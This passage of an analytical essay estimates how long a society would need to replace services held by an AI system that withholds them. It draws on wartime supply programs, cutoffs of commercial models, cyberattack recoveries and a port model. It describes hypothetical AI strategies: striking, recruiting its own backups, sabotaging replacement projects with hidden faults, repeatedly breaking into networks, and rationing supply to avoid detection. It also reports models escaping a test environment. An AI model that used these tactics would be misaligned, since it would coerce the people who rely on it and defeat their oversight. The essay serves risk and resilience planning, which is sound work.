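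Like most work on AI coercion, the essay assumes that the holder is a state or a company. Writers on loss of human control consider an AI system as the holder, but they mostly ask whether people could shut it down, not how long they would need to replace what it supplies. Neither group seems to have used the nitrogen or rubber programs, so applying them to AI is an inference, and it can support opposite conclusions.

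### Why the hold could be short

A few years ago, people themselves did nearly all the tasks they now give to AI systems, and many of those tasks are convenient rather than essential. Americans roughly halved their use of rubber in 1942, although they had relied on rubber tires for decades. A country that lost an AI service could likewise drop the least important uses and save its skilled staff for hospitals and power stations.

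It could also turn to rival systems. In June 2026 the American government ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recommends several hedges against such losses, including keeping open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run a copy.

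These models trail the leaders. British and American government testers tried the open-weight model Kimi K3 in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The test covered only hacking, but the result suggests that a rival system could take over many tasks and would fail at some of the hardest.

Pressure also brings money and cooperation. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that control of a chokepoint encourages stockpiling, subsidies and parallel industries over time. The American rubber companies' patent pool shows how quickly rivals can start to cooperate.

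Finally, people may be able to remove an AI system that holds a bottleneck, whereas Germany could not break the British blockade and the United States could not quickly retake Malaya. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers it fairly simple to shut down AI that runs only in data centres. The company running it could then restart an earlier copy. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Should You Honor an AI's Picket Line?* (2026) makes this point about AI systems that go on strike, which would have to persuade their own restored backups to join them. If an earlier copy does the job and behaves acceptably, a crash program is unnecessary.

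### Why the hold could be long

Switching off an AI system may be simple but too harmful to consider. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a "self-reinforcing dependence", in which companies that use AI work so fast that they need more AI to keep up. AI would then resemble a power grid, which nobody can switch off without immense harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI that runs power, communications and finance.

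The people who once did the work may also be gone. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that removing an AI system does not bring back the staff, unwritten know-how and confidence it displaced. Germany had BASF's engineers throughout the First World War. A country whose experts had retired would be closer to Britain in 1917, which had to build an ammonia works with almost nobody who had run one.

The American rubber program did not need Japanese engineers, but the engineers who remained to replace an AI system might depend on that system. Engineers increasingly use AI to write software, and an AI system that withheld its services could withhold them from the replacement program first.

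The loss could also be much broader than in Germany in 1914 or the United States in 1942, which each had one main material to replace. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* argues that AI dependence is worse than dependence on foreign oil, because a handful of companies control AI, which is spreading through power, finance, health care, logistics and defence. Governments might not fund a replacement, either. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, argues that control over the inputs to such a widely used technology tends to entrench itself, partly because economic power brings political power. An AI system with that influence might persuade officials to withhold the money.

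An AI that held a bottleneck could also interfere directly with the people building a substitute, or supply just enough to make a crash program look unnecessary. Britain in 1914 and Japan in 1942 had little chance to do either.

### Working methods and people who know them

Every wartime success relied on a process that somebody had already run, or at least on companies with experience of similar plants. For most services that AI now provides, the older method is well known, so the main question is how many people can still use it.

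The evidence comes mainly from brief interruptions. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study of Italian programmers who lost access to ChatGPT when Italy banned it. The ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of their code, and the less experienced programmers improved. But the study covered a short period in 2023, only months after ChatGPT appeared, when few people could have come to depend on it.

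*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) followed ten heavy users in South Korea through four working days without language models. All ten managed, but some put off tasks, accepted poorer writing or worked overtime. Some turned to other people and found them more helpful. One student said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and so had no earlier skill to go back to.

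One measure of how fast skills fade comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called polyps and can use software that points them out on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports on a Polish study of examinations done without the software, before and after clinics introduced it. The 19 experienced doctors in the study found adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after. The study covered only three months on each side, so a change in the mix of patients might explain some of the fall.

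A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after they used the software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before and 27.2 percent after. The 95 percent confidence interval allows a fall to about 23 percent, so the trial does not rule out a modest decline. Even in the Polish study, doctors kept about four-fifths of their detection rate.

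These doctors were still doing colonoscopies, and skills that nobody practises are a greater worry. In the magazine debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, replies that by then AI systems may have learned the unwritten knowledge from the workers. This is a good reply to her question of whether AI could manage without people. But it makes matters worse for people trying to manage without an AI system, because the holder would have the knowledge they needed.

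The builders' own dependence on AI is easier to quantify, at least for older tools. *Beyond Code* cites a field experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant completed 26 percent more tasks. If losing the assistant only reversed that gain, a twelve-month programming project would take about fifteen months. Newer systems can write whole programs, so losing them would delay the work more. Builders who know the work can still go back to doing it slowly, but those who have never learned it face a development project instead of a copying job. In the wartime cases, copying took one year and development took four or more.

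### Stocks

Nobody can stockpile a service the way they can stockpile rubber. If a hospital's scheduling system stops at noon, the hospital may be in trouble that afternoon. With no stock, cover time is zero, so the gap lasts as long as it takes to replace the service.

However, a country can store other ways of providing the service. A saved open-weight model does not run down with use, so if it is good enough for essential purposes, it can cover a cutoff for as long as the hardware lasts. The same is true of older software and staff who still practise with it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) recommends fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transitions because dependence makes a shutdown damaging. Just Security cites oil as a precedent. Industrial countries responded to the 1973 crisis by founding the International Energy Agency, whose members must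 hold emergency reserves.

A fallback that nobody has tested may be worth little. In 1941 American officials badly overestimated their rubber supply, even though they could count the rubber in a warehouse. Skills are harder to measure, and an organisation can find out whether its staff can still run the old system only by having them run it.

A lack of stocks makes the hold more painful but does not slow the replacement. It could lengthen the hold indirectly, because a government in immediate trouble may give in before it finishes its program.

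### Many sectors at once

Wartime programs competed for engineers and parts even when each made only one product, as the American butadiene and aviation fuel programs did. An AI failure across ten sectors would create the same competition on a larger scale.

Suppose a country loses ten services and has 1,000 engineers, who together need twelve months to rebuild any one of them. If they rebuild one service at a time, the first returns after a year and the last after ten years, and the average wait is five and a half years. If they divide themselves equally among all ten, every service takes ten years. A government that rebuilt the most essential service first would still get it back within a year, so losing the other nine would hardly delay it, though the last service would take much longer to return than if it had been the only one lost.

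The example probably exaggerates the wait, because replacements can share work. Sectors would fail together mainly if they used the same AI system, as Sienicki and Sienicki warn. One good substitute could then serve many of them, whereas in 1942 no single factory could have replaced rubber, steel and aviation fuel. If eight of the twelve months went into a common system and four into adapting it to each service, the engineers would restore the first service after a year and the last after four years.

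Broad dependence on AI is expensive in any case. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems seize energy networks and governments remove AI from critical infrastructure, which worsens public services. It estimates that the lost electricity would cost $2.26 trillion, the average of its figures for losing 5 percent and 15 percent of demand for three months. A government expecting losses like these might delay replacing the AI systems, which would prolong their control even if engineers could make the change quickly.

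### A holder that can reach the builders

Neither Germany's nitrogen works nor the American rubber plants faced anything like the repeated bombing of German synthetic oil plants in 1944. An AI system on the same networks as the people building replacement plants might do similar damage without bombs.

An AI system that holds a bottleneck could prevent anyone from deciding to build a replacement. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that an AI system could stop a government or a company board from meeting by freezing communications or transport. The paper's example is Kiro, an AI agent that deleted and rebuilt part of Amazon's cloud service in December 2025, causing an outage of over 13 hours. That was an accident, and an outage that short would not hold up a program that takes years. The AI system would have to keep causing such failures, and each one would give people another reason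 to disconnect it.

Misleading the builders would be harder to detect. Japan's synthetic fuel plant at Miike ran badly for years without any sabotage. An AI system that helped with designs or test results could introduce faults that look like ordinary engineering trouble, and the builders might spend years trying to fix them.

Recent events suggest that people cannot assume AI systems will stay separated from networks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test it thought was isolated, had broken into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski may be right to reject the claim that the models "went rogue" and to blame the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test, but the models still gained access.

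Bayesian Investor had argued that AI systems would also find it hard to communicate with each other well enough to strike, but later added a correction after learning that many of OpenAI's AI agents had been in contact for a month without anyone noticing. This weakens the case for relying on backups and rivals, because a restored copy or a competing model is a poor substitute if the AI holding the bottleneck can recruit it.

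The builders' best defence is to work on computers that the holder cannot reach and to have people check the results. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that any organisation can practise containment without owning an advanced model. These precautions would make the work slower and more expensive, but they need not stop it, just as moving inland to Leuna did not stop BASF.

The defence fails if the holder has spread too widely to avoid. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* leaves open whether anyone could shut down an AI system that had spread across personal computers. The research it suggests includes cutting off parts of the power grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. Either would also deprive the builders of power or working electronics. The times achieved in wartime would then be no guide, because they come from countries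 whose factories kept working.

A holder that still needs people would have reasons to stop short of this. Lee thinks that even an AI system directing a whole society would need tens of millions of humans for jobs such as mining and repairing cables. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself without people within ten years, while Lee puts the chance of that within twenty years below 10 percent. Until AI can do that, a system that wrecked the economy would risk its own supply of power and chips.

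### A date on which supply stops

The American rubber program grew quickly after Pearl Harbor because everyone could see what had happened. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 was just as visible. A bottleneck holder that wanted to keep its position would avoid cutting off supply at a single, obvious moment.

Gerlagh and Liski (2008) analyse a similar problem for oil in *Strategic resource dependence*. A seller owns a limited stock, and the buyer can pay for a substitute that arrives only after a fixed delay. During the delay, the buyer depends on the remaining stock, so waiting to order becomes riskier as the stock shrinks. To keep the buyer waiting, the seller has to offset this risk by supplying more oil now. Supply therefore rises as the stock falls, until the buyer orders the substitute. A buyer who judged the danger by current supply would underestimate it as the stock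 ran down.

An AI service has no stock to use up, so the result does not carry over directly. But the buyer's ability to manage without the service could shrink similarly as experts retire and offices discard old systems. A holder could compensate for this loss by making the service better or cheaper. Honest companies do the same, so a government could not infer the holder's intentions from good service.

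Small cuts in supply would not prompt much action either. Suppose losing a service completely would cost a country £100 million a month, and a substitute would cost £1 billion and take two years to build. After a complete cutoff, the substitute would pay for itself in ten months of use. If the holder withheld only 5 percent of the service, costing the country £5 million a month, the substitute would take almost seventeen years to pay for itself. By Olson's argument it would take even longer, because people would give up the least valuable 5 percent first.

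Governments can answer this by treating the substitute as insurance against a complete cutoff. If the same country thought there was a 10 percent chance each year of a complete cutoff, which would cost £2.4 billion during the two years of building, the expected loss would be £240 million a year. With the £60 million a year from the partial cut included, the substitute would pay for itself in a little over three years. But officials would have to believe the 10 percent estimate, and Jones did not act on similar warnings in 1941, when plantation rubber was still arriving.

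A holder also has reasons to avoid a complete cutoff. Broadberry and Harrison's *Economic Warfare and Sanctions since 1688* notes that a country can respond with violence when its survival is threatened. Making moderate demands and maintaining a nearly full supply would be safer for the holder, and might let it keep its position much longer than Japan kept control of America's rubber supply.

### What changes the length and what changes only the cost

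A difference between the wartime cases and an AI-held bottleneck makes the AI's hold last longer if it delays the start of work on a replacement, slows the slowest step in building it or stops the replacement from working. Other differences make a wait of the same length more harmful.

| | Germany in 1914, United States in 1942 | AI-held bottleneck | Effect on the hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
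| Other suppliers | Few and small | Rival and open-weight systems | Shorter, if they are independent of the holder |
| Removing the holder | Not possible in time | Possible while it runs only in known data centres | Much shorter |
| Known process | Yes, except for American butadiene from petroleum | Usually an older method | Little change, unless only the AI system has ever done the job |
| Experienced people | Yes | Fewer with each year of dependence | Longer |
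| Stocks | Thirteen months of rubber, under two months of nitrate | None, but fallback systems can stand ready | More costly |
| What was lost | One main material | Possibly many services | More costly, and longer for the less essential services |
| Holder's access to the builders | None, or occasional bombing | Possibly constant | Longer, perhaps without limit |
| Date of loss | Clear to everyone | Possibly none | Longer, because nobody starts |

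The first two rows are the main reasons to expect a shorter hold than in the wars, and both depend on the holder's access to other systems. A holder confined to known data centres faces rivals it cannot influence and owners who can switch it off, but one that has spread beyond them may face neither and could also obstruct the people building a replacement. Access therefore matters more than any other difference in the table. The wartime record offers little evidence about it, because no wartime holder could get inside the factories meant to replace it.

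## How long replacing an AI-held bottleneck might take

Replacing an AI system could take anywhere from a few days to several years, depending on what it controls. An office can move to another chatbot within a week, while a new chip factory takes about three years to build. The evidence for these times comes from disputes between governments and companies, cyberattacks, a software fault and ordinary construction projects, none of which involved an AI system resisting its users. The times are therefore most useful for cases where the AI system cannot interfere with the people replacing it.

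### Switching to another model

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company had refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) describes a six-month phase-out that also covered civilian agencies, but according to PBS, most agencies had to stop at once and only the Pentagon got six months.

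Civilian agencies moved quickly to replace Anthropic's models. Within days the health department was directing staff to ChatGPT and Gemini, as The Star's *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026) reports. A Treasury spokesman told FedScoop that about 100 engineers had moved to other coding tools "easily". The State Department switched its chatbot, StateChat, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Staff who had built their own tools on Claude had until 6 March to move them, according to Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026).

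StateChat got worse, at least for a while. The training data for its new model, GPT-4.1, ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. GPT-4.1 also scores lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many tests: 138, compared with 147 for Claude. OpenAI had already released models that scored above 150, so the department probably took the one it could set up fastest.

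The Pentagon took much longer. Its analysts used Claude largely through Maven, a Palantir platform that organises satellite images and other intelligence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's six-month deadline passed in late August. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Claude. On 5 October, 220 days after the order, the department announced that it had stopped using Claude.

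Michael also said that Maven had moved "months ago", but people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude for intelligence work the week before the announcement (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). The October date is safer, because Michael had a reason to make the move look smooth. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools are "not just plug and play".

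Replacing an AI system after a real cutoff could take more or less time than this. The Pentagon had little reason to hurry, because Claude kept working and the United States attacked Iran the day after the order. But it also expected help from the supplier. Hegseth gave Anthropic the six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026), and Trump threatened criminal consequences if the company did not cooperate. An AI system that was refusing to work would not help with the handover.

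Replacing the model may also leave users without the tools around it. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed the Pentagon's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, which did not allow users to build agents or connect the AI to their inboxes.

#### How much worse the substitute would be

The safest substitute is a saved open-weight model, but it may be weaker. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April, scored 151.6, compared with 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro, a closed model released three days later.

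The lag in months between open and closed AI models measures how old the open substitute's abilities are, not how long switching to it takes. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) calculates the lag as the time between an open model's release and the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as well. In June 2026 this gave 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, which had matched GPT-5.4 with a score of 51. The best closed model by then scored 60, so the lag in months made the open model look closer than it was.

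Open models' lag behind the frontier also depends on the task and the date. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of about three months in October 2025 and six to seven months for hacking skills in October 2026. Open models trailed by about seven months on a furniture assembly test. Models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

Someone whose work needs the newest closed model would therefore have to wait roughly four to seven months for an open-weight model of equal ability, and then install it. The wait could be longer if open developers depend on the model that disappeared, for example by training their own models on its outputs, a practice called distillation.

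#### Notice as a kind of stock

A service has no stock to draw on, so its cover time is the length of notice the supplier gives before ending it.

Notice has varied widely. The order for Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models came without notice at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026. The company's other models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so most customers had something to fall back on. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that the company began restoring access on 1 July, 19 days later, when a user who needed seven months to switch would still have been in the first month.

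OpenAI gave more notice to Cursor, a coding tool that the rocket company SpaceX had just bought. On 28 August OpenAI said it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, 76 days later. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that this was the longest notice the contract provided for. If Cursor had needed as long as the Pentagon, the gap would have been 144 days. It probably needed much less, because it already offered models from other companies.

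Nobody found out how long Grok Build would have needed to replace OpenAI's models, because OpenAI extended its access and then signed a new agreement on 2 December. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX uses the models. The threat to cut off access may have won OpenAI those terms.

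Replacing an office tool takes about a week. Replacing a model that engineers have built into a larger system takes around seven months, and if access ends without notice, the gap in service lasts just as long. Contracts could give governments some protection. Just Security recommends that countries that host each other's computing sign guarantees of continued service.

### Running physical networks by hand

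An AI system might run a port, a power grid or a hospital's records. If it stopped cooperating, staff would have to take over with older tools. Large cyberattacks and software failures have forced people to do this at short notice.

In December 2015 hackers took over the control computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The companies sent crews to the substations to close the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. The control centres took more than two months to recover fully, because the hackers had also wrecked the equipment that linked them to the substations.

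The shipping company Maersk lost nearly all its computers to the NotPetya malware in June 2017. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Meanwhile, they handled about 80 percent of the usual volume, largely by hand. They were also lucky. The only surviving copy of the data that controlled access to the network was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the machine before the malware arrived.

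| Event | Partial service | Full or nearly full service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ukrainian power distributors, 2015 | About 6 hours | More than 2 months for the control centres |
| Maersk, 2017 | At once, at about 80% of volume | 10 days for servers and PCs |
| Colonial Pipeline, United States, 2021 | 5 days | 8 days |
| Irish health service, 2021 | At once, on paper | About 130 days for 99% of applications |
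| CrowdStrike software fault, worldwide, 2024 | 6 days for 97% of computers | 10 days for 99% |

In most of these cases people restored the most important part of the service within a week, and the rest took between ten days and four months. The Irish health service was the slowest, and its hospitals went back to paper and cancelled many appointments. The criminals handed over the key to unlock its files after six days, and the accountancy firm PwC, which reviewed the attack, thought recovery would have taken considerably longer without it.

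The security company CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but technicians still had to repair many of the 8.5 million affected computers one at a time. An AI system that ran equipment at thousands of sites might leave a similar amount of repair work, even if its operators could shut it down in an hour.

Cover time varies more than replacement time in these cases. A hospital has almost no cover for its records, while a country usually has enough fuel and food stored beyond the port to last days or weeks. But stocks can run out faster than the formula suggests. After the Colonial Pipeline stopped, drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and many filling stations in the south-eastern United States ran dry within days.

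The table probably understates how hard it would be to replace a future AI system. Ukrainian crews knew how to work their substations by hand, and Irish doctors had used paper records before. A port built without manual controls would first have to install them, and one whose crane drivers had left years earlier would have to find or train new ones.

### Building new chip plants

The longest waits are for things that only a new factory can make. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced a plant in Arizona in May 2020, began building it in April 2021 and started volume production in late 2024, about three and a half years after construction began. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes less advanced chips, took 32 months from the start of construction to volume production. Both plants took less time than the 50 months BASF needed at Oppau, but about three times as long as it took to copy a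 working plant in the world wars.

Money does not guarantee even this speed. In January 2022 Intel announced a plant in Ohio that was due to open in 2025, but it has since postponed the opening to 2030 or later. The company was short of customers and cash, so the delay is weak evidence of how fast an urgent project could go.

A shortage of trained people can delay a plant that has both money and a proven design. In July 2023 TSMC postponed production in Arizona from 2024 to 2025 because it lacked workers skilled at installing the machinery, and it sent technicians from Taiwan. The actual delay was shorter than announced. If an AI system had been running the Taiwanese plants, TSMC might have had few technicians to send.

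Taking over an existing plant would be much faster than building one. After a fire in March 2021 at its plant in Naka, Japan, the chipmaker Renesas needed about three months to restore production to its previous level. Replacement would take longest for a country that had also lost the machines that make chips. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. It delivered prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the machines in volume production until about 2019.

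Chips already in use give a country a lot of time to replace a lost supply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that chips last five years, that their ages are evenly spread, and that essential services need half of them. A country that lost all new supply would then have enough chips for essential services for two and a half years. If a replacement plant took 32 to 42 months, the gap would be 2 to 12 months. However, any growth that depended on new chips would stop at once.

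### A port that stops, in numbers

In this example, an AI system that runs the cranes at a country's only large port stops working for the cranes' owners. All the numbers are invented except the first ten days, which is how long Maersk took to rebuild its computers.

The port normally handles 1,000 containers a day, and the country's essential needs come to 600. For ten days crews move 100 containers a day by hand. They then get clean computers and older software, which let them move 400 a day. After another 30 days of repairs they reach 600. Warehouses inland hold 12,000 containers of essential goods.

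Replacement time is 40 days. The stock falls by 500 containers a day for ten days and by 200 a day for the next 30, which leaves 1,000 on day 40. If the port had stayed at 400 a day, those 1,000 would have lasted another five days. Cover time is therefore 45 days, the gap is minus 5 days, and nobody goes without anything essential.

With no stock, the gap lasts 40 days. The country gets a sixth of its essential goods for the first ten days and two-thirds for the next 30.

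Suppose instead that the stock is there but nobody knows how to work the cranes with the older software, and training takes 90 days. The port then moves 100 containers a day for 100 days and recovers fully on day 130. The stock runs out on day 24 because the crews bring in so little while they train, leaving a gap of 106 days before full recovery.

Obstruction is harder to model, and there is little evidence to base a model on. In September 2026 an American appeals court accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing military work. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges were considering what a supplier might do and saw no reason to doubt its good intentions.

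For the port, suppose that the AI system breaks back in at random moments, once every T days on average. Each break-in wipes out all the crews' progress, until they have worked for R days in a row without one and can lock the system out. The average time this takes is

T × (e^(R/T) − 1)

where e is about 2.718 and R is 40 days. The stock lasts between 24 and 45 days, depending on when the break-ins come.

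| Assumption changed | Replacement time (days) | Cover time (days) | Gap (days) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 | 45 | −5 |
| No stock | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| No trained staff | 130 | 24 | 106 |
| Break-in every 90 days on average | 50 | 24 to 45 | 5 to 26 |
| Break-in every 30 days on average | 84 | 24 to 45 | 39 to 60 |
| Break-in every 10 days on average | 536 | 24 to 45 | 491 to 512 |

Losing the stock can lengthen the gap by at most the time the stock would have covered, which here is 45 days. Losing the staff adds the training time and also makes the stock run out sooner, so its effect depends on how long training takes. If crews could learn the work in 20 days, the gap would be 36 days, slightly less than with no stock.

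The delay from obstruction has no such limit. Occasional break-ins cause less delay than a lack of trained staff, but the average wait grows very quickly once break-ins come faster than crews can finish repairs. With a break-in every five days, the average wait would be about 41 years.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that each break-in destroys everything. If the crews instead divide the 40 days of work into four ten-day parts and disconnect each part from the network when it is finished, a break-in destroys only the part they are working on. With a break-in every ten days, the average wait then falls from 536 days to 69.

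Cutting essential needs also helps. If the government could get by on 400 containers a day, the port would meet that need on day 10, with about three-quarters of the stock left. Without trained staff, the gap would shrink from 106 days to 60.
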